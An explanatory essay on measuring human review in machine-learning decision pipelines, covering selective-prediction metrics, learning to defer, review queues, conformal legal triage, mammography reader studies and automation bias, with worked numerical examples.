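Suppose two models each decide 100 cases. Model A gets 10 wrong, all among the 20 cases where it is least confident. Model B gets 8 wrong, spread evenly over its range of confidence. A platform that considered only accuracy would choose B. But if the platform sends each model's 20 least confident cases to a reviewer who is always right, the reviewer corrects all 10 of A's errors and only a fifth of B's, which leaves A with no errors and B with 6.4 on average.

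| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share | Cases decided without a person, out of all cases | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | Wrong automatic decisions, out of all automatic decisions | 0% | 8% |
| Escaped errors | Wrong automatic decisions, out of all cases | 0% | 6.4% |
| Caught errors | Escalated errors, out of all the model's errors | 100% | 20% |
| Wasted reviews | Escalated cases that the model had right, out of all escalated cases | 50% | 92% |

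The rate of escaped errors is the automated share multiplied by the selective risk (0.8 × 8% = 6.4%). It falls whenever the machine decides fewer cases, even if the rule is no better at finding errors. The share of caught errors can also mislead, since a rule that escalated everything would catch every error. It is fairer to compare the rule with random escalation, which catches errors in proportion to the number of cases it sends. Model B catches 20% of errors, the same share as random escalation would, so its confidence scores don't help the rule find errors.

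A's advantage also depends on the number of reviews. If its errors are spread evenly among its 20 least confident cases, escalating *k* of those cases leaves 10 − *k*/2 errors, while B leaves 8 − 0.08*k*. A is therefore the better choice only if the platform can review at least five cases in every hundred. A can keep its advantage even with a fairly poor reviewer. With 20 reviews per hundred cases and a reviewer who is wrong about 5% of B's escalated cases, A stays ahead unless the reviewer is wrong about more than 37% of A's, which are presumably harder.

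### The risk-coverage curve and its area

To compare models without fixing the number of reviews, researchers sort the cases by the model's confidence and calculate the selective risk *R*(*c*) for every automated share *c*. The result is the risk-coverage curve (coverage being the field's word for the automated share), and its usual summary is the area under it:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc$$

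A lower AURC is better. Model B's curve is flat at 8%, so its AURC is 0.08. Model A's curve stays at zero until the automated share passes 80% and then climbs to 10%, giving an AURC of about 0.011. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the risk for any loss function, not just the error rate, which helps when one class is rare.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. An error in the most confident case raises the selective risk at every automated share, especially at small shares, where there are few correct decisions to dilute it. Suppose a third model is wrong in only one of 100 cases, the one where it is most confident. Its AURC is 0.052, almost five times as bad as model A's,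 although A makes ten times as many errors.

Their replacement, AUGRC, uses the rate of escaped errors instead of the selective risk:

$$\text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc$$

This is the average rate of escaped errors over all automated shares. Model A and the model with one confident error both score about 0.01, and model B scores 0.04. If *a* is the model's accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a correct decision has higher confidence than a wrong one, then

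$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

From this formula, Traub and colleagues show that better accuracy or better ranking always improves AUGRC when the other stays the same. AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AURC gave a method a better score than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking. The rival made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs, accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. A few bad reference labels can therefore decide a comparison based on AURC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

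Neither area includes the reviewers' performance. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas and assigns the deferred images to a separate pathway for radiologists, without counting them as correctly classified. The areas also average over levels of automation that the platform will never use. With only three reviews per hundred cases, model A leaves 8.5 errors and model B leaves 7.8, even though A scores better on both areas. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which a policy that did best when 50–70% of cases were automated had a favourable area but a worse error rate at 80%.

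A platform with a set risk limit can instead measure how many cases the machine could decide within that limit. *SIEVES* (2026) notes that this number can be more relevant for deployment than AURC, but a few answers can change it on a small dataset. If the machine decides 100 cases and the limit is 1%, a second error would exceed the limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, chooses a threshold to keep risk within a target at a stated level of statistical confidence, then checks the actual risk on separate data.

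All these measures, in their usual form, treat every error as equally bad. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own cost *L* for a wrong answer, a value of 1 for a right one, and a cost $C_R$ for refusing a question that the model could have answered. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the model should answer when

$$p\ge\frac{L-C_R}{1+L}$$

With $C_R$ set to 2, answering requires at least 50% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, and 86% when it is 20. Weighting errors by their penalties can change how models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher utility score (0.82 against 0.73) and declined 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. The size of the utility gap depends on the benchmark's design, in which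 half the questions called for a refusal and language models estimated the penalties, with humans checking a selection.

### When the reviewer is better than the model

A threshold on the model's confidence ignores the reviewer's chance of being right. Research on learning to defer trains a model and an escalation rule to account for the reviewer's abilities. Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their optimal rule compares the person's chance of being right with the model's, as Nalisnick and colleagues do for delegation. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that this generalises an older rule for rejecting uncertain cases, which uses a fixed penalty in place of the expert's accuracy. A single confidence threshold is therefore the right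 rule for a reviewer who is equally likely to be right on every case.

If each review has a cost *c*, measured in errors, the rule becomes

$$\text{escalate when}\quad \Pr(\text{person right}\mid x)-\Pr(\text{model right}\mid x)>c$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same condition for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one. If reviewers can handle only so many cases, the platform should send them the cases with the largest difference.

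Suppose a platform has 1,000 sarcastic posts and 1,000 posts with medical claims, and its reviewers have time for half of them. The model classifies 70% of the sarcastic posts and 85% of the medical ones correctly. The reviewers, who have medical training, classify 72% and 98% correctly. A confidence threshold would send them the sarcastic posts, where the model is less sure, and gain 20 correct decisions. Sending them the medical posts instead would gain 130. The platform has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on each kind of post to discover this.

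*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several reviewers, the rule should compare the classifier with whichever reviewer is best at that case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to reviewers whose accuracy changes over time. The platform then needs each reviewer's current accuracy, and an assessment made at hiring may be out of date.

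These measurements require many decisions on cases with trusted labels. To estimate an accuracy near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a platform needs about 138 such decisions. Estimating it separately for each of 50 reviewers on each of ten kinds of post takes about 69,000. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to reduce this number by training one model on the whole group of reviewers. The model uses a few of a person's past decisions to predict which other cases that person would get right, and generates artificial labels for training the escalation rule. In the most extreme test, it had only two labelled examples per class from each person.

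Ramgolam and colleagues report results close to those of a rule trained on complete labels, but their ten reviewers were simulated. On the datasets with ten classes, each reviewer was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two. A few examples are enough to reveal such a pattern. Real reviewers make errors within every class, and the reasons for those errors may be much harder to learn from a small sample.

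### Queues and delay

In the example of 100,000 posts, reviewers receive 1,675 posts. If they have time for only 1,200, chosen at random, and the rest stay on the platform unreviewed, the platform will remove about 464 violations instead of 648. Its overall recall drops from 64.8% to 46.4%, even though the classifier and the reviewers are as accurate as before. Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first would reduce the loss if the scores rank the flagged posts well.

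A team with enough capacity to handle every post may still handle them too late. Makhijani and colleagues built a simulator of Facebook's review queues to study such problems before the company reassigned or hired anyone. It replays past jobs using their arrival times, their review times, and the reviewers' schedules and skills. Its main measures include utilisation, the fraction of reviewers' available time spent on jobs, and turnaround time, the time from a job's arrival to the final decision.

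In one simulation, reviewers in Texas took on a second queue. The team had 1,660 hours available, and its work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation increased only from 96.4% to 99.6%, but average turnaround time rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). This happened because spare time, which absorbs random bursts of work, shrank from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest queueing model, turnaround time is inversely proportional to spare time, which would predict roughly an eightfold increase, close to the sevenfold increase in the simulation.

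A post that attracts 100 views a minute would get about 315 views before a decision at the shorter turnaround time and about 2,240 at the longer one, but both pipelines would record the same caught error. Makhijani and colleagues therefore also measure review value, which compares the bad experiences a review prevents with the effort it takes. Review value can depend on a post's expected future views, the severity of the violation and the time needed for the review.

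The best order for the queue depends on reviewer capacity too. The researchers compared two ways to share reviewers among three groups of queues. The first and third groups held most of the valuable work. One method gave strict priority to the first group, then the second, then the third. The other reserved 40% of assignments for the second group and gave the rest to the first and third. Strict priority prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on the first group. With more reviewers, the other method did better because it reached the valuable jobs in the third group sooner. The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, since the plots use simulated data and the company obscured the scales.

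### The cost of finding more violations

When a classifier ranks posts for review, recall rises with the number of posts that people read, but each additional violation takes more reading to find. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues measured this trade-off on Nigerian Twitter in *NAIJAHATE* (2024). Annotators labelled 30,000 random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful. As in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the classifier was too inaccurate for automatic removal, so the researchers considered sending the highest-scoring tweets to people.

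Reviewing the top 1% of tweets would find 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% would find 76%. At about 920,000 tweets a day, that means 9,200 or 92,000 daily reviews. Tonneau and colleagues consider 9,200 feasible for a small team. At the measured prevalence, about one in ten of the first 9,200 tweets would be hateful, but only about one in 350 of the next 82,800. An average over all 92,000 reviews would hide this drop.

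The estimates are uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% estimate is about 46% to 72%, and the increase from 60% to 76% represents about eight tweets. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see. It counts all hateful tweets equally, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest that future work measure recall by views.

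### Legal triage on 1,000 human rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested whether a legal pipeline could decide the easy cases by itself and send the difficult ones to a lawyer. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, though several of the findings are unfavourable to such products. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court had found one in 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases.

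The pipeline first used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or a simple model based on word frequencies to score how strongly each paragraph of facts suggested a violation. It then combined the scores for each case using several mathematical methods. Finally, it applied conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set will contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The pipeline decided the case if the set contained a single outcome and sent it to a person if the set contained both.

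The language models scored only a sample of 200 cases, half of them with a violation. On this sample, combining the paragraph scores did not improve the ranking of cases. GPT-5.5's estimate for the whole case had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.783 for its combined paragraph scores. The figures for Opus were 0.830 and 0.816. The word-frequency model reached 0.837 with a plain average of its paragraph scores. All the confidence intervals overlapped.

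Calibration became much worse. The expected calibration error rose from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. Saka traces the damage to a Bayesian formula that starts with the odds of a violation in the training data and updates them with each paragraph. If *b* is the training base rate of 0.898 and $p_i$ the score of paragraph *i*, the final odds are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\prod_i\frac{p_i/b}{(1-p_i)/(1-b)}$$

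A paragraph raises the odds only if its score is above 0.898. If a case had 25 paragraphs that each scored 0.8, which points towards a violation, the formula would put the probability of a violation at practically zero. In the paper's worked example, the Court had found a violation and nine paragraphs scored between 0.56 and 0.97, with a plain average of 0.79, but the formula gave a probability of 0.121. The formula pulled this probability away from the majority outcome, although Saka writes that it pulled probabilities towards it. The formula also treats the paragraphs as independent evidence, so it counts overlapping facts many times. Saka removed another method, Dempster–Shafer combination, which ranked cases hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.541) and was wrong on three-quarters of the cases it decided with confidence.

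Saka argues that the pipeline's real benefit is in choosing which cases to escalate. With a conformal target of 90%, the combined Opus system let errors escape in 4.7% of all cases, compared with 7.3% for Opus alone. But it decided only 21.5% of cases, compared with 50.6%. Its selective risk, the share of decided cases that were wrong, was therefore 22%, compared with 14% for Opus alone. If Opus alone had sent more cases to people at random until it too decided 21.5%, errors would have escaped in about 3.1% of all cases. On this evidence, the combined system let fewer errors through because it decided fewer cases.

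Other measures on the same sample give conflicting results. Opus alone had the better AURC (0.207, against 0.236 for the combined system), but at a required accuracy of 95%, the combined system could decide 11% of cases and Opus alone only 2%. Saka fitted the scores for these curves on the same cases used to draw them, so the curves are rough guides.

For the final test, Saka recalibrated the scores, set a separate threshold for each outcome, and required statistical evidence that the accuracy of automatic decisions would stay above a floor. The test covered all 1,000 cases, split at random 200 times into halves for calibration and testing. It must have used the word-frequency model, because the language models had scored only 200 cases. The table gives the results for a 95% floor, alongside two comparisons derived from the reported figures: a rule that always answers "violation", and the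 errors that would be caught by escalating the same number of cases at random.

| Measure | Untuned system | Tuned system | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share | 29.1% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 85.9% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Escaped errors, out of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| Caught errors | 72.1% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Errors caught by random escalation | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0% |

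Always predicting a violation would be 89.8% accurate, which makes the tuned system's 96.8% less impressive. The system still cuts the error rate from 10.2% to 3.2%, but only on the cases it decided automatically. The abstract doesn't report how few these were, but its figures are enough for an estimate. If 0.5% of all cases get a wrong automatic decision and 3.2% of automatic decisions are wrong, the system decides about 16% of cases. The results table gives 14%, which is close enough given the rounding. Lawyers would still have to read about 860 of the 1,000 cases, and the system would have decided about 85% of those correctly.

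A conformal guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, not among automatic decisions alone. A set that contains both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the cases with a single outcome. The untuned system met its 95% guarantee, with errors in only 3.8% of all cases. But it decided just 29% of cases, and about one in seven of those decisions was wrong. It also caught hardly more errors than random escalation would have.

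The tuned system met its error limit for the common outcome but not for the rare one, in which the Court found no violation. For these cases, the error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the random splits, although the method was supposed to allow this in only 5%. Saka reports the failure and recommends more calibration data. This makes sense because showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 cases without a single error, and half of the test set contains only about 51 cases without a violation.

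Saka also gives a rule for setting the threshold by cost: a decision is automated if its probability of error is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, decisions with less than a 5% chance of error are automated. The rule assumes that the lawyer is always right. The count of caught errors relies on the same assumption, because no lawyer reviewed any of the escalated cases.

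## Measuring the human decision

In the example of 100,000 posts, the reviewers confirm 90% of the violations they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the other posts. Reviewers' errors depend on the advice they have seen, how common violations are in the queue, how much work is waiting and which kinds of case arrive, so a platform can't measure those two rates once and reuse them. A change to the classifier can change the reviewers' accuracy, even if the same people work under the same rules.

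### Two models of a reader with a machine

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) compares two models of a radiologist who uses a computer-aided detection tool, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The paper works through the equations for missed cancers, and those for false alarms have the same form.

In the parallel model, the reader searches the film alone, then looks at the marks, and then judges every feature that either of them has found. The pair misses a cancer if both overlook it, or if the reader examines it and wrongly dismisses it. Let *m* be the probability that the tool misses a cancer, *h* the probability that the reader overlooks it, and *k* the probability that the reader dismisses a cancer that one of them has found. If these errors are independent,

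$$\Pr(\text{missed cancer})=mh+k(1-mh)$$

With *m* = 10%, *h* = 20% and *k* = 10%, the reader would miss 28% of cancers alone and 11.8% with the tool. A better tool can't do harm in this model, because it only adds to what the reader examines. If the tool and the reader tend to overlook the same cancers, the formula needs a covariance term, as it does for any two stages with correlated errors.

Strigini and colleagues doubt that people work this way. Readers may search less carefully when they know that marks are coming, and they may judge a feature differently depending on who found it. Searching and judging may not even be separate steps. Their sequential model therefore drops these assumptions and treats the reader's decision as a response to the tool's output:

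$$\Pr(H_f)=\Pr(H_f\mid M_s)\Pr(M_s)+\Pr(H_f\mid M_f)\Pr(M_f)$$

Here $H_f$ means that the human fails, $M_s$ that the machine succeeds and $M_f$ that it fails. In this model, improving the machine can make the whole system worse. Suppose a tool marks 80% of cancers, and readers miss 10% of the marked ones and 30% of the others. The system misses 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 14% of cancers. A new version marks 90%. Readers come to trust it and look less closely at unmarked films, so they still miss 10% of the marked cancers but miss 60% of the others. The system then misses 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 15%. If the readers had kept their old habits, the new version would have cut the misses to 12%.

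These numbers are invented, and readers may not adapt so quickly. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are rare in screening and the tool seldom misses one, so readers may not see enough failures to notice that the tool's failure rate has changed.

The mix of cases matters as well. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that are hypothetical but realistic in size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
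|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Missed by the tool | 7% | 41% |
| Missed by the reader when the tool succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Missed by the reader when the tool fails | 18% | 90% |

The same readers with the same tool miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice. Suppose the developers can cut the tool's misses to a tenth, but only for either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. In practice, improving the tool on easy cancers would lower its own miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, but would lower the miss rate of readers and tool together only from 18.9% to 18.7%. Improving it on difficult cancers would lower the tool's miss rate less, to 6.7%, but the combined rate more, to 17.1%. A developer who compared the two versions by the tool's sensitivity would therefore choose the one with which readers miss more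 cancers.

The difference comes from how much the reader depends on the tool. When the tool fails, the reader's miss rate rises by 4 percentage points on easy cancers and by 50 on difficult ones. Strigini and colleagues call this increase an importance index. Even with a tool that never failed, the system would miss 16.6% of cancers, because readers miss some that the tool marks.

A reader can miss far more of the cancers that a tool missed than of those it caught, even if the tool has no influence on the reader. Suppose the reader never looks at the tool's marks. Half of the cancers are clear, and the tool misses 5% of these while the reader misses 10%. The other half are faint, and the tool misses 55% while the reader misses 70%. The reader will then miss 65% of the cancers that the tool missed and only 29% of the others, because both miss more of the faint ones. To separate influence from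 difficulty, researchers need people to judge the same cases with and without the tool.

### The mammography reader studies

In a British trial, 50 film readers each examined 180 cases twice, once with marks from a detection tool and once without. Sixty of the cases were cancers. On average, the tool made no significant difference to the share of cancers the readers found or the share of healthy women they cleared.

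Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the data in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*. Without the tool, readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions (24.7%). The tool had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those. If readers had acted on every correct mark and kept all their other correct decisions, they would have missed the cancer in 14.3% of decisions.

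With the tool, readers corrected 220 of their earlier errors on cancers and made 202 new ones, so the gains and losses nearly balanced. Where the tool had marked the cancer correctly, 147 decisions improved and 113 got worse. Where it had failed to do so, 73 improved and 89 got worse. Many of these changes are probably noise, because readers often change their minds between two viewings of the same film. But a statistical test found that the direction of the changes depended on whether the tool was right (p = 0.03), which noise alone would not cause.

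The trial contained few cancers that the tool had missed, so the researchers ran two further studies. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes them. The researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the tool had missed. The tool had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the tool and found 52% of the cancers. This sensitivity was so low that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the tool, and this second group found 68% of the cancers.

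| Correct decisions | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the sensitivities were 61% and 73%, still a significant difference. The comparison is weaker because readers were not randomly assigned to the groups. The group with the tool recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those with correctly marked cancers, so part of the difference may come from its readers being more reluctant to recall women. That reluctance can't easily explain why the difference grew from 9 points on correctly marked cancers to 25 on unmarked ones.

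The readers' behaviour was also fairly sensible. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases had no marks, so at most one in four unmarked cases was a cancer. In the new set, one in three unmarked cases was a cancer, and nobody had warned the readers of the change. Five of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire thought the tool's marks had been more useful than before.

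A separate study, covered in Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, found a similar but smaller effect. Of the cancers the tool did not mark, doctors identified 37.4% without the tool and 30.1% with it. For the cancers it did mark, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.7% without the tool and 83.1% with it.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed the original trial, grouping readers by skill and cancers by difficulty. For the 44 less skilled readers, the tool raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

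The loss among the best readers was measured on about 90 decisions, and the researchers drew both dividing lines after seeing the results. They also chose the best readers by their scores without the tool, and people selected for a high score tend to score lower the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because their measure of skill was only weakly related to sensitivity. But the top six found more of the difficult cancers unaided than the others did (40% against 29%), so some of the drop could be chance.

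### How a machine's errors become human errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can cause errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. People often attribute both to complacency. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that diligent people can make errors of omission too.

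One way a reader can come to miss a cancer starts with a more sensitive tool, which usually places more false marks on the film. Each false mark takes time and attention to dismiss, so a reader who is busy with them may not finish searching the rest of the film. This reader might even miss a cancer that the tool marked correctly, without having trusted the tool at all.

A tool can also change decisions in borderline cases. A cautious reader who might otherwise recall a woman because of a faint shadow may wait to see whether the tool marks it. Observers in the British project saw readers use the marks as evidence, although the developers meant them only to draw attention. One reader said of a difficult film, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided to recall the woman.

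Workload makes checking harder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates seemed to be further from the truth when they were hurried. The researchers had too little data for a formal test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Requiring reviewers to fill in an extra form for every disagreement could therefore raise their error rate, although it would look like a safeguard.

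### Measuring reliance on advice

A reviewer who is right after seeing advice may have been right all along. Researchers therefore record the decision before and after the advice, and count only the cases where relying on it could change the result. Two measures are common:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong at first, then adopted correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first, with correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right at first, and kept the answer}}{\text{right at first, with wrong advice}}$$

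RAIR stands for relative AI reliance, and RSR for relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always followed the machine would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) in 46 physicians who answered multiple-choice questions on skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong (RAIR 64.3%). They kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (RSR 64.6%).

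Whether the advice helped depended on these two percentages and on how often each applied. The physicians gained because they had 171 chances to correct an error and only 48 to be misled. If those numbers were reversed and the percentages stayed the same, they would have corrected about 31 answers and changed about 61 correct answers to wrong ones. If a platform switched to a weaker model, the advice could go from helping to hurting while both reliance scores stayed the same.

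Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour under study. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Scores from a two-step experiment may therefore be too optimistic for a pipeline that shows the advice at once. Some pipelines do use two steps. In the Swedish MASAI trial, readers first examined each film without the machine's marks and then looked at the marks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026).

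Estimates of automation bias range from severe to negligible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a severe effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment made errors persuasive by establishing trust first. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

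In other experiments, people resisted most wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 5,264 observations in which pathologists used a model. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

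The choice of denominator accounts for some of the spread. The harm in the lung trial was 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where that could happen. An accurate model produces a low rate of harm over all decisions even if people follow it blindly. If most advice is correct, people also have more chances to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, which could explain part of the result from West Point. The lung trial is still evidence that people correct machines, because nine in ten of the model's errors did no such harm, although some of those may have been errors that the pathologist would have made anyway.

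### How prevalence changes decisions

Reviewers also respond to how often violations turn up. A standard model from the study of perception, signal detection theory, shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose each post gives the reviewer an impression of guilt. Among harmless posts the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and among violations one with mean *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should condemn a post when the impression exceeds

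$$c=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where π is the prevalence in the queue. When violations are rarer, the reviewer should require stronger evidence.

In the example of 100,000 posts, 43% of the reviewers' queue are violations. With *d* = 2, a reviewer who followed this rule would catch 80% of the violations and clear 87% of the harmless posts. When the platform loosens retrieval, violations fall to 28% of the queue, and the same reviewer would catch 70% of them and clear 93% of the harmless posts. The AUROC of the reviewer's impressions is 0.92 in both queues, so a test of ranking ability would not detect this change.

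If reviewers adjust to the prevalence of violations, an improvement earlier in the pipeline can lower the recall of the whole pipeline. With reviewers who always confirm 90% of violations, loosening retrieval raised recall from 64.8% to 68.4%. With reviewers who adjust, recall would fall from 58% to 53%, even though more violations reach them. Real reviewers probably give different weights to missed violations and wrongful removals, and they may not adjust this precisely, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

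Some experiments suggest that the prevalence of disease affects radiologists' judgements. Alberdi and colleagues cite one study of lung disease that found this effect, and another in which mammography readers' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. The test contained many more cancers than the clinic, but tests also differ from clinical work in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the weak correlation. In the British reader studies, prevalence can't explain the difference between readers with and without the tool, because both groups saw the same cases. But half of those cases were cancers, compared with less than 1% in screening, so neither group's sensitivity is a safe estimate for daily work.

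A platform can measure reviewers at the usual prevalence by adding cases with known answers to the normal queue. Alberdi and colleagues suggest adding a few fictitious cases with wrong machine output, mainly to remind readers that the tool makes errors. These cases could also measure how often readers catch such errors, but slowly. Estimating a miss rate near 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 planted cases, or about 49,000 films if one in every 200 is planted. Planting them more often would produce an estimate sooner but would raise the prevalence that readers experience.

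### Agreement between reviewers and reversal on appeal

Few platforms know the truth about every case, so they often measure how far reviewers agree. Raw agreement is high by chance when nearly all cases are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce, given how often each reviewer condemns a post. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

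Kappa depends on the proportion of violations in the queue as well as on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of violations and clear 95% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent. In a queue where 43% of posts are violations, they agree on 87% of posts and kappa is 0.73. In a random sample where 1% are violations, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.13. A manager who compared the two kappas might send the reviewers for retraining even though their accuracy is the same in both cases.

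Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they have all seen the same advice. The detection tool left some cancers unmarked, and for seven of these, at least 18 of the 20 readers with the tool decided not to recall the woman. For two of the seven, none of the 20 recalled her, but 6 of the 19 readers without the tool recalled one of these two women and 4 recalled the other. Experienced readers thought that both cancers were probably invisible, so the recalls may have been lucky guesses. A platform that wants to learn about its reviewers from their agreement should measure it on cases that they judge separately and before they see any score.

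Reviewers may have low agreement because they are careless or because they are applying a vague rule to cases that could go either way. Giving the same reviewer some cases twice helps distinguish these causes, since a careless reviewer will also disagree with their own earlier decisions.

Appeals seem to offer a more independent check, because someone with a reason to object has examined the decision. But the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns, depends heavily on who appeals. The example pipeline removes 648 violations and about 48 harmless posts, so 7% of its removals are wrong. Suppose half of the wrongly penalised users and 5% of the correctly penalised users appeal, and a second team overturns 90% of the wrongful removals it sees and 5% of the correct ones. The platform receives about 56 appeals and reverses 41% of them. If a simpler form encourages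 20% of correctly penalised users to appeal, the reversal rate falls to 18%, even though the reviewers made the same decisions.

Appeals against removals also can't reveal the 72 violations that reviewers wrongly cleared or the 280 that never reached them. Appeals would expose those errors only if people who reported a post could challenge the decision to leave it up. If the second team can see the first decision, it may defer to it, which would lower the reversal rate and make the original reviewers seem more accurate. Successful appeals are still useful for finding individual mistakes to correct, and their number can help detect a sudden problem with one rule, as long as the habits of the people who appeal haven't also changed.

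### Explanation quality and decision quality

Developers often attach an explanation to the machine's advice, such as a highlighted region or a list of sources, and measure the explanation's quality separately, for example by checking whether a cited document supports the answer or whether users find the reasons clear. In a pipeline, a good score matters only if it predicts better decisions, and in particular if the explanation helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

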